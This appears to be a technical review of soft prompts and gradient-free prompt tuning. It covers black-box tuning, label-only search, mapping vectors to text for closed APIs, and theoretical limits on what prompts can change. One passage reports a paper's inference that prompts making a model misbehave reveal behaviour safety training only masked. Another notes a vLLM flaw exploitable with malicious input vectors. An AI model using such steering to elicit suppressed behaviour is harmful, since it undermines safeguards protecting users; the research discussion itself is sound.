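Li and colleagues observed this in models that read both images and text. In four of these models, the vectors for image patches had average lengths from 4.6 to 57, compared with about 1 for text, and they changed direction more slowly from layer to layer. In a fifth model, Ovis 2.5, the image vectors had an average length of 64 but changed about as fast as the text vectors. These models had learned to use long vectors during training, so they are only a rough guide to how a frozen text model will treat a long soft prompt.

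A vector's length also changes the effect of a mutation. The first layer responds almost entirely to direction, and noise of a fixed size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. If the vectors grow during a run, mutations have less effect even though σ stays the same.

The scaling rule in *BBTv2* uses the measured spread of the model's own values. Sun and colleagues found that, in some models, a few extreme values in the upper layers made this measurement far too large. They therefore clipped values more than three standard deviations from the mean, and repeated the clipping five times before taking the final measurement.

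### What goes in and what comes back

Papers often call a model a "black box" without separating access to its inputs from access to its outputs. A user may be able to send vectors or only text, and may get back token probabilities, sampled text or just a label.

In 2022, Sun and colleagues assumed generous access for BBT, through a hosted service that would accept vectors and return logits, the raw scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. For two-label film reviews, each call would return 32 × 2 scores, or about 0.25 KB. They estimated the upload at about 6 KB, including 2 KB for the prompt. But 2 KB is only enough for the 500 numbers in the random subspace, since the full prompt of 51,200 numbers would take about 205 KB. The service would therefore also have to store the random matrix and construct each prompt itself.

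*Reliable Gradient-free and Likelihood-free Prompt Tuning* (Shen, Ghosh et al., 2023) studies a stricter case, in which the user can give the model vectors but gets back only labels.

| Setting | What goes in | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| BBT | Vectors | Logits for the label words |
| Shen and colleagues' label-only method | Vectors | The chosen label |
| QD-LLM with GPT-4-turbo | Text | Generated text |
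| A model the user runs | Vectors or text | Text, probabilities or internal values |

With an open-weight model, the user can choose the output that suits the task.

### Searching with labels alone

Shen and colleagues kept most of BBT's setup, including its model and its 500-dimensional random subspace. Without logits, they could score a prompt only by counting how many examples the model labelled correctly. CMA-ES was unreliable with this score and often got stuck on poor prompts.

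They turned instead to Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior distribution over the subspace coordinates *z* and updates it using the training labels:

p(z | labels) ∝ p(labels | z) × p(z)

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the correct labels under that prompt. A service that returns only labels doesn't reveal it. Simulation-based inference gets around this by treating the model as a simulator. It tries a prompt, compares the resulting labels with the correct ones, and keeps the prompt if they are close enough. The version that Shen and colleagues used is called ABC-SMC:

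1. Test one random prompt and use its number of mistakes as the first limit.
2. Draw random prompts until 100 of them stay within the limit.
3. Lower the limit by one mistake.
4. Pick a survivor at random, add noise and test the result. Repeat until 100 new prompts stay within the limit.
5. Go back to step 3, and stop when the limit is low enough.

Suppose there are 32 examples and the first prompt gets 14 wrong. The first 100 survivors then make at most 14 mistakes each, the next 100 at most 13, and so on. The noise in each coordinate has the same spread as the previous survivors' values for that coordinate. At the end, the 100 remaining prompts vote on each new text, which takes 100 model runs per answer.

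This is much like evolution, with mutation, selection and a population, except that candidates have to meet a fixed standard instead of competing on rank. Standard ABC-SMC also weights each survivor so that the collection approximates the distribution on the left of the formula, but in these experiments nearly all the weight could end up on a single prompt. Weighting the survivors equally raised the average score from 68.65 to 70.09, but weakened the justification for reading the collection as a Bayesian posterior.

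BBT with logits averaged 72.94 in the same study. Losing the logits made almost no difference on film reviews (86.51 against 86.93), but on DBPedia, which has 14 categories, the score fell from 76.94 to 57.41. MRPC was the only task where the label-only method did much better than BBT (80.78 against 75.95).

That advantage is probably not real, because 80.78 is again close to the score for always answering "yes". The calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, also suggests this. If all 100 prompts always voted "yes", they would be 100% confident and 68.4% accurate, a gap of 0.316, which is close to the reported error of 0.309. Without MRPC, the averages are 68.31 for the label-only method and 72.44 for BBT, so losing the logits lowered the average by about four points.

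The gap was larger with BERT-Large, where the label-only method scored 66.40 on film reviews and BBT scored 74.77. When logits were available, Shen and colleagues also improved on BBT by running CMA-ES ten times from different starting points and averaging the ten prompts' predictions. This scored 74.39 on the original seven tasks.

Few people now need this exact method, because anyone who can send vectors to their own model can normally read its probabilities too. The underlying problem remains for open-ended behaviour, where the only score may be whether each generated text passes a test.

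### Which services accept vectors

vLLM, NIM, Dynamo and AWS's Neuron version of vLLM all accept vectors, but they are programs that users run on their own or rented machines. All four require the operator to switch the feature on.

Accepting vectors from users carries security risks. The vLLM documentation warns that vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server and tells operators to enable the feature only for trusted users. NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a more serious bug that affected vLLM from version 0.10.2 until version 0.11.1 fixed it. A maliciously constructed block of vectors could corrupt the server's memory, crash it and potentially let an attacker run code on the machine. Even with that bug fixed, a company serving the public has less reason to accept arbitrary vectors than a researcher working alone.

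A service supports soft prompts only if it accepts vectors as the prompt when generating text. Two terms make this support look more common than it is. An "OpenAI-compatible" server uses OpenAI's request format, but vLLM and NVIDIA add their own field for vectors, so compatibility doesn't mean that OpenAI's service accepts that field. Many companies also offer an "embeddings" service, but it usually turns text into vectors for uses such as search, instead of generating text from vectors.

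Guo and colleagues report that GPT-4-turbo did not accept vectors directly, so they had to convert each evolved vector to the nearest vocabulary token and send text instead.

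## Approximating a vector through a text-only API

A text-only API accepts only text, so an evolved vector has to be converted into words before it can affect a closed model. There are three main ways to do this. The search can replace each vector with the vocabulary token that has the closest embedding, or it can give the vectors to an open-weight model that writes an instruction for the closed one. The newest approach trains a model to translate finished soft prompts into plain descriptions. In all three, the closed model receives only text, so the search can't produce any behaviour that a text prompt couldn't.

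### Swapping each vector for the nearest token

Nearest-token replacement handles each soft vector separately. For the vector p_i, it picks the token

t_i = argmin over v in V of ‖p_i − e(v)‖

where V is the vocabulary, e(v) is the embedding of token v, and the bars mean straight-line distance. Guo and colleagues applied this rule each time QD-LLM needed an output from GPT-4-turbo, while the search itself kept working on the vectors.

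Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and the vocabulary has two words, "calm" at (1, 0) and "angry" at (0, 1).

| Soft vector | Distance to "calm" | Distance to "angry" | Word sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.36 | 1.06 | calm |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.57 | 0.85 | calm |
| (0.45, 0.5) | 0.74 | 0.67 | angry |

The first two vectors are clearly different, but the API receives the same word for both. An open-weight model given the vectors themselves could respond differently to each.

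The boundary between the two words is the diagonal line where the coordinates are equal, and (0.6, 0.4) is 0.14 away from it. A mutation shorter than 0.14 can't change the text, while one slightly longer can replace the word with its opposite. The score is therefore flat within each region and jumps at the boundaries. If an evolution strategy's step size is too small, every variant in a generation will produce the same text, and any differences between their scores will be due to chance.

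This is especially bad for QD-LLM's targeted mutation, which relies on shifts of only 0.01. In the example, the boundary is 14 times that far away, and with 32,768 coordinates, most of a random shift goes in irrelevant directions. GPT-4 will almost always receive the same text before and after the shift. When it does, any difference between its answers is sampling noise.

Suppose a program's length, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.30 the first time and 0.34 the second. The estimated slope is then 4, although the prompt hasn't changed. In the rare cases where a token does change, the estimate treats the effect of swapping a whole word as that of a tiny shift.

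The choice of token also depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the soft vector is (0.3, 0.3), one token is at (2, 2) and another is at (0.1, 0). The second token is closer in a straight line, but its direction differs from the soft vector's by 45 degrees. The first has the higher cosine similarity because it points in exactly the same direction. Most current models respond mainly to a vector's direction in the first layer, so the first token may well be the better substitute.

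Even the chosen tokens may not reach the closed model unchanged. The search has to join them into a string, which the service's tokenizer then splits into tokens again. If two neighbouring tokens are "un" and "kind", the model may receive the single token "unkind".

In effect, this method searches over short strings of tokens. The vectors only determine which strings it tries and in what order.

### QD-LLM on GPT-4

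With nearest-token replacement, QD-LLM reached a QD-Score of 27.2 on HumanEval with GPT-4, compared with 21.4 for the best competing method, a gain of 27%. On Llama-3-70B, which received the vectors directly, the scores were 26.3 and 19.8, a gain of 33%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the approximation keeps most of the benefit.

The two percentage gains can't isolate the effect of replacing the vectors with their nearest tokens, because they come from different models with different baselines. Both the best baseline and QD-LLM had higher absolute scores on GPT-4. If the reported margins are 95% intervals, as they are for the main results, each percentage could also be off by about eight points, which is more than the gap between them. Measuring the effect of replacement would require running the same model twice, once with the vectors and once with their nearest tokens.

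It isn't clear that the evolved tokens helped. The ablation that removed prompt evolution used only Llama, and QD-LLM still scored 22.1 there, 12% above the best baseline. That gain came from the way QD-LLM sorts and combines programs, which probably also accounts for part of GPT-4's 27%. Running GPT-4 with eight random tokens, or with none, would show how much the search over vectors contributes.

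The replacement rule needs an embedding for every token, but OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4-turbo's embedding table, and Guo and colleagues don't say which table they used. They may have used one from an open-weight model, but then "nearest" would mean nearest in that model's embedding space, which might be quite different from GPT-4-turbo's.

They report that the average distance between a vector and its replacement was 0.12 in "normalized embedding space", and they describe the error as bounded. But the average doesn't establish a bound, since some vectors could be much further from their tokens. More importantly, a small distance between inputs doesn't guarantee a small difference in behaviour unless there is a limit on how quickly the model's behaviour can change with its input, and they don't give one.

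The 0.12 figure is also surprisingly small. If "normalized" means scaled to length one, 0.12 corresponds to an angle of about seven degrees. But one exploratory mutation moves a typical Qwen3-8B embedding by about 1.26 on this scale. Either the embeddings in the table were much longer, the mutations were smaller than stated, or "normalized" means something else.

### Does the replaced prompt still work?

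A simpler test is to replace each vector in a working soft prompt with the nearest token embedding and measure how much of the benefit remains. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* that none of it does. They suggest this is because token embeddings are so sparse in a high-dimensional space that the nearest one is usually far away, and because the model was never trained on the vectors between them and may behave erratically when given one.

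They state the result in their introduction without giving figures. Their closest experiment used T5-small, a small Google model, on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. They compared ordinary soft prompts with PEZ, a method that keeps continuous vectors but computes the loss and its gradient at the nearest tokens. PEZ therefore resembles what QD-LLM does with GPT-4, except that it uses gradients. The best soft prompt reached 62% accuracy, while PEZ reached 38%, the same as using no prompt.

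Those numbers add up to 100, which suggests that the model gave the same answer to every question in each case. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so always answering "yes" would score 62% and always answering "no" would score 38%. The nearest tokens to the 100-vector soft prompts fit this explanation, because they repeatedly include "yes" among unrelated Romanian words. If so, the soft prompt had learned almost nothing about the questions, and the experiment is weak evidence of how much a useful prompt would lose.

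A September 2026 experiment on object detection had a less extreme result. It used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model that reads images and text, with soft prompts of one to three vectors trained by gradients. The score was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding the right objects in the right places. These are the averages over nine datasets:

| Prompt | Average score |
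|---|---|
| No soft prompt | 8.9 |
| Trained soft prompt | 13.1 |
| Nearest text tokens | 9.9 |

By these averages, replacement kept one point of the 4.2-point improvement, or about a quarter, although the researchers describe it as retaining most of the improvement. It kept about a third on the six datasets where the replaced prompt still beat no soft prompt. On two others it did worse than no soft prompt, and on the last nothing worked.

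Even this may be optimistic for evolved prompts. The detection prompts started as copies of the embedding for a blank space, and their nearest tokens stayed close to it, whereas a soft prompt that starts as random noise doesn't begin at a real token's embedding. Some of the remaining benefit could also come simply from putting an extra token or two between the image and the text.

The same researchers also trained four soft prompts, each with ten vectors, to make a smaller model add or multiply lists of numbers. With these prompts, the model answered correctly between 86% and 100% of the time. Yet the nearest token to each of the 40 vectors was the same rare musical symbol. Replacing the vectors with their nearest tokens would turn all four prompts into the same string of ten symbols, which couldn't indicate whether to add or multiply.

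### Having an open model write the instruction

A soft prompt doesn't have to go to the model that someone wants to steer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *InstructZero*, gave it to Vicuna-13B, an open-weight model, and used the text that Vicuna wrote as an instruction for ChatGPT. The search adjusts a list *z* of only ten numbers, and each evaluation has four steps:

1. Multiply *z* by a fixed random matrix *A* to get a soft prompt of three, five or ten vectors.
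2. Join the soft prompt to five worked examples of the task, and have Vicuna write an instruction.
3. Give ChatGPT that instruction with 20 validation questions.
4. Return the share of right answers to the optimiser.

In symbols, the search maximises

H(z) = E[ h( f(v, x), y ) ], with v = g(Az, examples)

where *g* is Vicuna, *f* is ChatGPT, and *h* scores the answer to question *x* against the right answer *y*. The random matrix does the same job as in Black-Box Tuning. Ten numbers can be enough here because the worked examples already show Vicuna what the task is, so the soft prompt only has to vary the instruction.

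For the task of picking the stronger of two animals, the best instruction in one round was to find the most dangerous animal in the zoo, which scored 65% on the validation questions. The best instruction in the next round was to say which of the two animals was stronger, and it scored 80%. A clumsier but more explicit version scored 100% in the round after that.

### Choosing the next candidate

InstructZero uses Bayesian optimisation instead of a plain evolution strategy. After each round, it fits a statistical model to all the scores so far. For any new *z*, this model predicts both a score and how uncertain that prediction is. The optimiser then looks for the *z* with the highest expected improvement:

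EI(z) = E[ max(0, H(z) − best score so far) ]

Suppose the best score so far is 0.80. One candidate will almost certainly score 0.82, so its expected improvement is 0.02. Another is equally likely to score 0.70 or 0.95. Its average is only slightly higher, at 0.825, but a score of 0.70 would only use up a test and would count as zero improvement, not as a loss. Its expected improvement is therefore half of 0.15, or 0.075, so the optimiser picks it.

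InstructZero uses an evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES, to search for the values of *z* with the highest expected improvement, which requires no calls to either language model. It then tests the top 25, which takes 500 ChatGPT answers per round. Chen and colleagues argue that Bayesian optimisation explores more efficiently than CMA-ES alone, but none of their ablations uses CMA-ES for the whole search.

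The statistical model also needs a measure of similarity between candidates. Two very different soft prompts may lead Vicuna to write equivalent instructions, so InstructZero treats soft prompts as similar if their instructions lead ChatGPT to similar answers. This measure improved results on nine of ten tasks. On one of them, negating a sentence, accuracy rose from 39% to 80%.

### How well InstructZero worked

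Chen and colleagues tested InstructZero on 32 tasks, most with short answers, such as sorting words or translating a phrase. It did at least as well as two alternatives on all of them. One alternative was APE, in which ChatGPT writes the candidate instructions. The other used the same models and the same number of soft prompts but chose them all at random. The second comparison is more useful because it shows that the optimiser added something beyond trying many instructions and keeping the best.

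InstructZero also compared the optimised soft prompt with a handwritten request for an instruction. On the task of listing a word's letters, accuracy was 100% with the soft prompt and 0% with the handwritten request. But InstructZero had tested many instructions and kept the best, so the gap reflects the benefits of both the soft prompt and selection.

An instruction can score well without accurately describing the task. One task gave an atomic number and asked for the element. InstructZero's best instruction was "Create a new element using the periodic table", and ChatGPT got every answer right with it. A person reading that instruction would be misled about the task, and another model might take it literally.

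### Searching a fixed list of instructions

Vicuna's part can be smaller still. Hu, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Localized Zeroth-Order Prompt Optimization*, introduced ZOPO, which creates all its candidate instructions before the search begins. It gives random soft prompts to Vicuna, throws away duplicate instructions, and stops once it has a pool of a set size. They found that 500 was enough. Each instruction gets a vector *z*, taken from inside Vicuna at the last position of its input, and the search moves between these vectors:

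z_next = the pool member nearest to z + ηĝ(z)

where ĝ is an estimated gradient and η is the learning rate. ZOPO fits a statistical model to the scores of nearby instructions and uses the slope of the fitted surface, so it doesn't need a fresh set of test shifts for each step. When the model is too uncertain, ZOPO tests some neighbouring instructions first.

ZOPO also replaces a vector with the nearest available point, but here each point is a complete instruction. It only optimises the choice from a pool of instructions, so it can't improve on the best one in the pool. The soft prompts serve only to make the pool varied.

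Hu and colleagues argue that finding the best instruction is rarely worth the effort, because most tasks have several good ones that a local search can find sooner. They used ChatGPT as the closed model and evaluated up to 165 instructions per task. ZOPO matched or beat every competitor on 14 of 20 difficult tasks, including four where it tied at 100%. It beat EvoPrompt, which evolves the wording directly, on 17. It did badly on some tasks, scoring 25.7% on one about the second letter of a word, where APE scored 74.7%.

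A later version used no soft prompts. ChatGPT wrote the pool, and a separate sentence-embedding model supplied the vectors. Accuracy on the second-letter task rose to 96.7%, and this version was best on ten of the 20 tasks. Neither version was clearly better overall, but the result shows that a search can work in a continuous space without soft prompts.

In these tests, InstructZero beat APE on 12 of the 20 tasks, lost on seven and tied on one. Its own paper reported a win on every task, so that result seems to depend on the setup.

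### Many soft prompts, one instruction

Using an open model to write the instructions still leaves flat regions, as nearest-token replacement does. In *PRESTO*, Chu, Lee and Kim (2025) gave 10,000 different soft prompts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and got only about 6,500 different instructions. On average across their tasks, more than 1,000 of the soft prompts produced the same instruction. A search that drew from the 10,000 at random would use over a tenth of its evaluations on that instruction.

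Different soft prompts can produce the same instruction, and earlier methods treated these duplicates as waste. INSTINCT, a successor to InstructZero, spreads out its soft prompts to make different instructions more likely, and ZOPO discards the duplicates. PRESTO keeps them because they provide information without extra calls. When it scores an instruction, it gives the same score to every soft prompt that produced it, and trains a network on all of them to predict the scores of untested candidates. It also trains the network to give equal predictions to soft prompts that share an untested instruction. Chu and colleagues say this provides 14 times as much scored data from the same number of calls.

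The method generates all 10,000 instructions before the search, which takes a lot of computation on the open model but no calls to the closed one. It also assumes that both models are deterministic. If the closed model samples its answers, every soft prompt in a group would receive the same score even when that score was high by chance, and the largest groups could give the network a thousand copies of the error.

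### Translating a finished soft prompt

InstructZero uses soft prompts to shape how an instruction is written. Translation starts with a soft prompt that already performs a task and aims to describe in words what it does. The tokens nearest to the soft prompt are a poor guide because they can contradict the task, an effect called prompt waywardness. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, May 2026) instead trains a dedicated translator.

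They first used gradients to train a soft prompt of 20 vectors for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of hundreds of language tasks, and paired each soft prompt with a written description of its task. The translator is a second copy of that model, fine-tuned with LoRA to take a soft prompt as input and write the matching description. They trained the main version on 539 tasks, with ten paraphrases of each description to reduce overfitting, and tested it on 96 others.

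For each test task, they produced ten text translations of the soft prompt, tried them on the task's training examples and kept the best. They used it as a text prompt and measured ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's output and the correct one. The translations averaged 0.22, roughly 32% of the original soft prompts' average of about 0.7. About 84% of the translations did at least as well as a generic prompt that only asked for the best prediction.

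Most of the gap comes from the human-written descriptions the translator was trained to produce. On the training tasks, those descriptions scored only 0.236, so a translator that reproduced them perfectly would still score far below the soft prompts. A soft prompt trained on hundreds of examples can pick up details, such as the exact form of the answers, that a general description may leave out. Kongsomjit and colleagues say the descriptions in their data cover what the task is but not how to solve it.

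### Where translation transfers and where it fails

The translations also worked on a closed model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. When Kongsomjit and colleagues gave it the same texts, performance didn't drop, and all the fluent prompts did better than they had on Llama. The often garbled output of an earlier method, InSPEcT, did worse than the generic prompt. This is encouraging evidence that readable text can carry some of a soft prompt's content to another company's model, although they tested only one such model.

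The translator identified at least some of the right categories for six of seven classification datasets from outside its training collection. It failed on SST-5, a set of film reviews graded from terrible to great, which it described as a task of sorting sentences into invitations, retweets and information.

The soft prompt for SST-5 probably did contain the right information, because a second translator, trained only on classification tasks, recovered all five of the dataset's labels. Some of the main translator's partial successes were also misleading. For example, it listed "entertainment" and "health" among the categories of a news dataset that has neither. A fluent description can therefore be wrong, and only testing it on the task will reveal the error.

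A readable prompt should also be compared with one produced by the same procedure without a soft prompt. In the September 2026 object-detection experiments, the model described images with its soft prompt switched on, and a summary of those descriptions became a text prompt that scored 12.5. The same procedure without a soft prompt scored 12.2, so the soft prompt contributed very little to the final text.

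Kongsomjit and colleagues also expect soft prompts made for a new base model to need a new translator. The first translator took about three days of computing on one high-end chip. All their soft prompts came from gradient training on tasks with known answers. Nobody has shown that the translator works on evolved soft prompts, or on ones that change a model's tone instead of defining a task.

This route optimises the soft prompt for the open model and separately trains the translator to match written descriptions. The closed model's score doesn't guide either step. Translation can therefore export a finished prompt, but it is a poor replacement for the scoring step inside a search. One soft prompt for sorting sentences about "pity", "empathy" and three similar words was only 41% accurate, yet the classification translator named all five labels correctly. A much better soft prompt for the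 same task could get the same translation, and a search that scored the translations could not rank it higher.

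## What a prompt can change in a frozen model

When a search fails to get a certain behaviour out of a model, either it missed a prompt that works or no such prompt exists. It's hard to tell which from experiments, because a failure shows only that one search, with one budget and one starting point, didn't find a prompt. Ruling a behaviour out takes a mathematical argument about the frozen weights, and most such arguments so far apply to much simpler models than the ones people want to steer.

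### One attention layer

The formula from He and colleagues showed that a soft prompt takes a share λ of a head's attention but can't change the text tokens' weights relative to one another. Petrov, Torr and Bibi showed in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023) that a single soft vector therefore pulls the head's output towards a fixed vector, μ. The text affects only λ, which sets how far the output moves towards μ. With several soft vectors, μ is a weighted average of their values, so it can vary with the input. In practice it hardly did, because the attention was divided among the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input.

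Fine-tuning has no such restriction because it can change the query and key matrices, and therefore which tokens a head attends to most. To show the difference, Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to sort ten digits in ascending order, with 91% accuracy. After fine-tuning to sort in descending order, it got 85% right. With a one-vector prefix tuned for the same task, it got none right, because the original model attends to the smallest digits first and a prefix can't reverse that.

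### Two examples that no prompt can fit

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* that for some tasks a longer prompt wouldn't help, however long it was. Their proof uses two inputs that end in the same token but need different outputs at that position. Because the last token is the same, its query is the same, so the soft prompt contributes the same μ to both, and only the shares of attention differ.

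Suppose the head's outputs for the two inputs are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the task requires them to swap. The first output can move only along the line towards μ, so it can reach (0, 2) only if μ lies beyond that point, up and to the left. The second output can reach (2, 0) only if μ lies beyond that point, down and to the right. No single μ meets both conditions, and adding more vectors to the prompt still produces only one μ.

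Tuning the weights solves the same task easily. Wang and colleagues built three datasets of this kind and found that lengthening the prompt eventually stopped reducing the error, while a small LoRA update to the layer after attention brought it below 10⁻¹⁰.

The proof assumes one layer with one head, no normalisation, and attention matrices of full rank (they don't collapse any direction to zero). In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) drop the full-rank assumption and allow several heads. They point out that full rank is unrealistic, since each head's value matrix in BERT-base has a rank of only 64 in a space of 768 dimensions. Their version involves *h* + 1 target outputs for a layer with *h* heads, which makes sense because each head adds another μ that can be set.

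### Deeper models

A soft prompt can still change the attention pattern of the next layer, and Petrov and colleagues derive how, ignoring everything between the two layers. If every position gives the soft prompt the same share λ, the score for position *i* attending to position *j* becomes

(1 − λ)² × old score + λ(1 − λ)t_iᵀHμ + λ(1 − λ)μᵀHt_j + λ²μᵀHμ

where t_i is the first layer's output at position *i* without the prompt, and *H* combines the second layer's query and key matrices. The second and fourth terms are the same for every *j*, so the softmax cancels them. The third term raises the score of any token whose vector matches a certain direction, no matter which token is attending to it. A soft prompt could therefore make the second layer attend more to all the numbers in a text, for example. It couldn't directly teach that layer a new rule about which pairs of tokens belong together,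 which fine-tuning can do by changing *H*.

Petrov and colleagues rely on experiments for models with more layers, where the effects are harder to analyse. They trained a small model to sort numbers in ascending order, sort them in descending order, add one or add two, without telling it which task to do. It did each about a quarter of the time. A tuned prefix made it do the chosen task correctly at least 90% of the time. In a 40-layer version, a prefix also made the model sort in ascending order and then add one, a combination it had never seen, with 93% accuracy. But the prefix reached only 1% accuracy on a task that needed a new skill, replacing each number with how often it occurs. In a four-layer model, LoRA learned that task to 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trainable values scored zero.

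One paper concludes that prompts can bring out and combine skills a model learned in training but can't add new ones. From this it infers that when a prompt makes a model misbehave, safety training had only masked the behaviour. The inference is plausible, but it rests on experiments with toy models, and in the deeper ones, failing to find a working prefix by tuning doesn't prove that none exists.

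### Transformers built to be prompted

Other theorems seem to show the opposite. Petrov and colleagues also describe a transformer in which one soft vector can produce any sequence of tokens up to a fixed length. Each coordinate of the vector encodes one output token, and the model reads one coordinate at each step. If the vocabulary has four tokens and the desired output is tokens 3, 1 and 4, the vector is (0.5, 0, 0.75). A single text token from that vocabulary could select only four outputs.

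Wang and colleagues prove that, for any error tolerance, a single transformer can approximate every function in a large class, given the right soft prompt for each function. The class contains all sequence-to-sequence functions whose output changes no faster than some fixed rate as the input changes.

The proof divides inputs and outputs into a grid. If each has two coordinates between 0 and 1 and the grid spacing is 0.1, there are 100 possible inputs and 100 possible outputs, so there are 100¹⁰⁰ functions from one to the other. A prompt of 200 coordinates, with ten possible values each, can number them all. The weights are designed so that the transformer applies the function whose number is in the prompt, which means the prompt is again, in effect, the complete table of answers.

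The claim is that there is a transformer that works for every function, not that every transformer does. Nobody trained Llama or GPT to read its prompt as a numbered table, and Yu and colleagues mention the extreme case of a transformer that outputs zero whatever the prompt.

These constructions can also be too large to use. Meyer and colleagues calculate that the one in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (2025) would need a prompt of more than 10^(10^640) values to memorise two short input–output pairs in a model as wide as BERT-base.

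There is some evidence that a real model can use the extra freedom that soft vectors have over tokens. When Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a prompt, they got 24,426 different completions. By varying one soft vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences without trying to find them all, though most of those sequences may be useless.

### How much a prompt can store

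Meyer and colleagues set a limit that applies to any transformer, including left-to-right ones. Suppose someone wants *k* inputs to produce *k* particular outputs, each *m* vectors long, using a soft prompt of *n* vectors of width *d*. The share of all possible output combinations that any such prompt can reach is at most

[ (3Lr/ε)ⁿ / (r/3ε)^(mk) ]^d

where *r* is the greatest length a vector may have, ε is the tolerated error, and *L* limits how strongly the output can react to a change in the input. The top of the fraction counts prompts that differ enough to matter, and the bottom counts outputs that differ enough to matter. Once there are many more outputs than prompts, most output combinations are out of reach.

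If r = 1, ε = 0.01 and L = 10, that point comes at about 2.3 output vectors per soft vector, or 114 for a prompt of 50 soft vectors. Raising L to a million increases the limit for that prompt only to 278, because the limit grows logarithmically with L. Doubling the prompt's length doubles the limit, so capacity grows at most linearly with length.

This limit applies to storing arbitrary answers. Steering usually requires much less, because an instruction such as "answer politely" affects millions of outputs without listing any of them, and the frozen weights supply the details. By the theorem, most combinations of answers are unreachable, but the useful ones may be among the few that a prompt can reach.

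Meyer and colleagues also prove a ceiling that holds however long the prompt is, and offer this as an explanation for why language models do worse with long contexts. However, the ceiling in their formula is roughly (2Lr)^d inputs or higher. With a width of 768 and Lr = 1, that is more than 10²³⁰, far too high to explain anything people observe in practice.

Wang and colleagues give a lower bound that also grows linearly, since some sets of *n* examples need at least *n* soft vectors in a one-layer model. They contrast this with LoRA, but *n* vectors of dimension *d* contain *nd* numbers, and their own bound for LoRA is also proportional to *nd*. The comparison therefore leaves open whether prompts need more parameters than LoRA.

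### A mixture of two coins

Genewein and colleagues tested a different kind of limit with coin flips. They trained networks on sequences that each came from a coin with a random bias. The best strategy is to estimate the bias from the flips so far, predicting heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after *h* heads in *n* flips, and the trained networks came close to it. The six-vector soft prompt that beat every text prefix made a network predict optimally for a single target coin, which landed on one side 20% of the time.

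The harder target was a mixture in which each sequence came from a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal chances. After 12 heads and 10 tails, the sequence probably came from the 80% coin, so the best predictor gives heads a probability of 76%. The original network would give about 54%. Adding extra heads in a text prefix could raise the network's prediction, but it would also raise the prediction after 10 heads and 12 tails, when the right answer is 24%.

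The network starts with a uniform prior over all biases. A prefix acts as evidence that can sharpen or shift this distribution but can't split it into two separate peaks. This limit depends on the training data. A network trained only on those two coins could still assign probability to both.

This theory doesn't cover soft vectors, because no sequence of flips corresponds to them, so Genewein and colleagues tested them. Soft prompts improved predictions on the mixture, but neither 6 nor 25 vectors reached the optimum, whereas LoRA and full fine-tuning of the transformer did. They tuned the prompts with gradients, which may have missed better prompts, so the result is strong evidence of a limit in this small model but not proof.

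Another of their results suggests that prompts can do more than bring out trained skills. They tuned a soft prompt for the same mixture on an untrained transformer with random weights. The transformer then predicted almost optimally for 50 flips, the length used in tuning, but quickly got worse after that. Tuning a prompt had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, an older type of network, so the transformer's structure must provide something for a soft prompt to work with even before training.

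### Which next tokens a prompt can produce

Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, asked the question of real language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B. They chose a target probability for every token in the vocabulary and tuned a prompt of five vectors to make the model's next-token probabilities match. They measured the mismatch as

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)]

where *p* is the target, *q* is the model's output and the sum is over all tokens *v*. A perfect match scores zero.

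Some combinations of token scores are impossible to produce with any prompt. The model computes the scores for all tokens from one final vector. If that vector has 1,024 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the 50,000 scores have only 1,024 degrees of freedom. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

How hard a random target was to produce depended on its entropy, or how widely the probability is spread. Prompts could easily produce near-certainty about one token or an almost even spread over the whole vocabulary, but targets in between were the hardest. The same pattern appeared in models with random weights, so training isn't the cause, and the researchers don't settle on an explanation. One possibility is that the two extremes require little detail, while a random target in between specifies separate probabilities for thousands of tokens.

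Targets taken from a language model's output were much easier to match than random ones with the same entropy, which is the more encouraging result for steering. This held even when the targets came from a different model, or when the researchers shuffled which token got which probability. Targets in which a few tokens stood out were also easier to match, and ordinary language looks more like these than like the random targets.

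Vectors generally did better than text in these tests, but the results depended heavily on the starting point. The reported mismatch is therefore the smallest that a gradient search found, and a better prompt may exist. The tests also cover only one token at a time, whereas steering a whole answer means influencing hundreds in a row.

### Long answers and long prompts

Yu and colleagues proved, for text prompts only, that a prompt much shorter than the answer has little effect on the model's average loss over the whole answer. This may be because the prompt's share of attention shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every position received equal attention, ten prompt tokens would get half of it when followed by ten other tokens, but only 1% when followed by 990.

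A behaviour can still persist, because the theorem compares the model's predictions for a fixed answer with and without the prompt. If the prompt makes the first sentence German, the model then has German text to continue and can stay in German with little further influence from the prompt.

Very long prompts have the reverse problem. A ten-token question that follows 990 prompt tokens makes up only 1% of the input. Yu and colleagues proved that with a long enough prompt, a model is almost equally likely to give a particular answer to any two questions with the same length and last token.

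It is unclear how much of this applies to soft prompts. A search can tune a soft vector to attract more attention than any real token would, which should delay the dilution. The counting argument also changes. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10²³⁵ text prompts of 50 tokens but more possible 51-token answers, so some of those answers must be out of reach. Soft prompts don't form a finite set, so a limit on them has to come from how finely the model can distinguish them, as in the bound by Meyer and colleagues.

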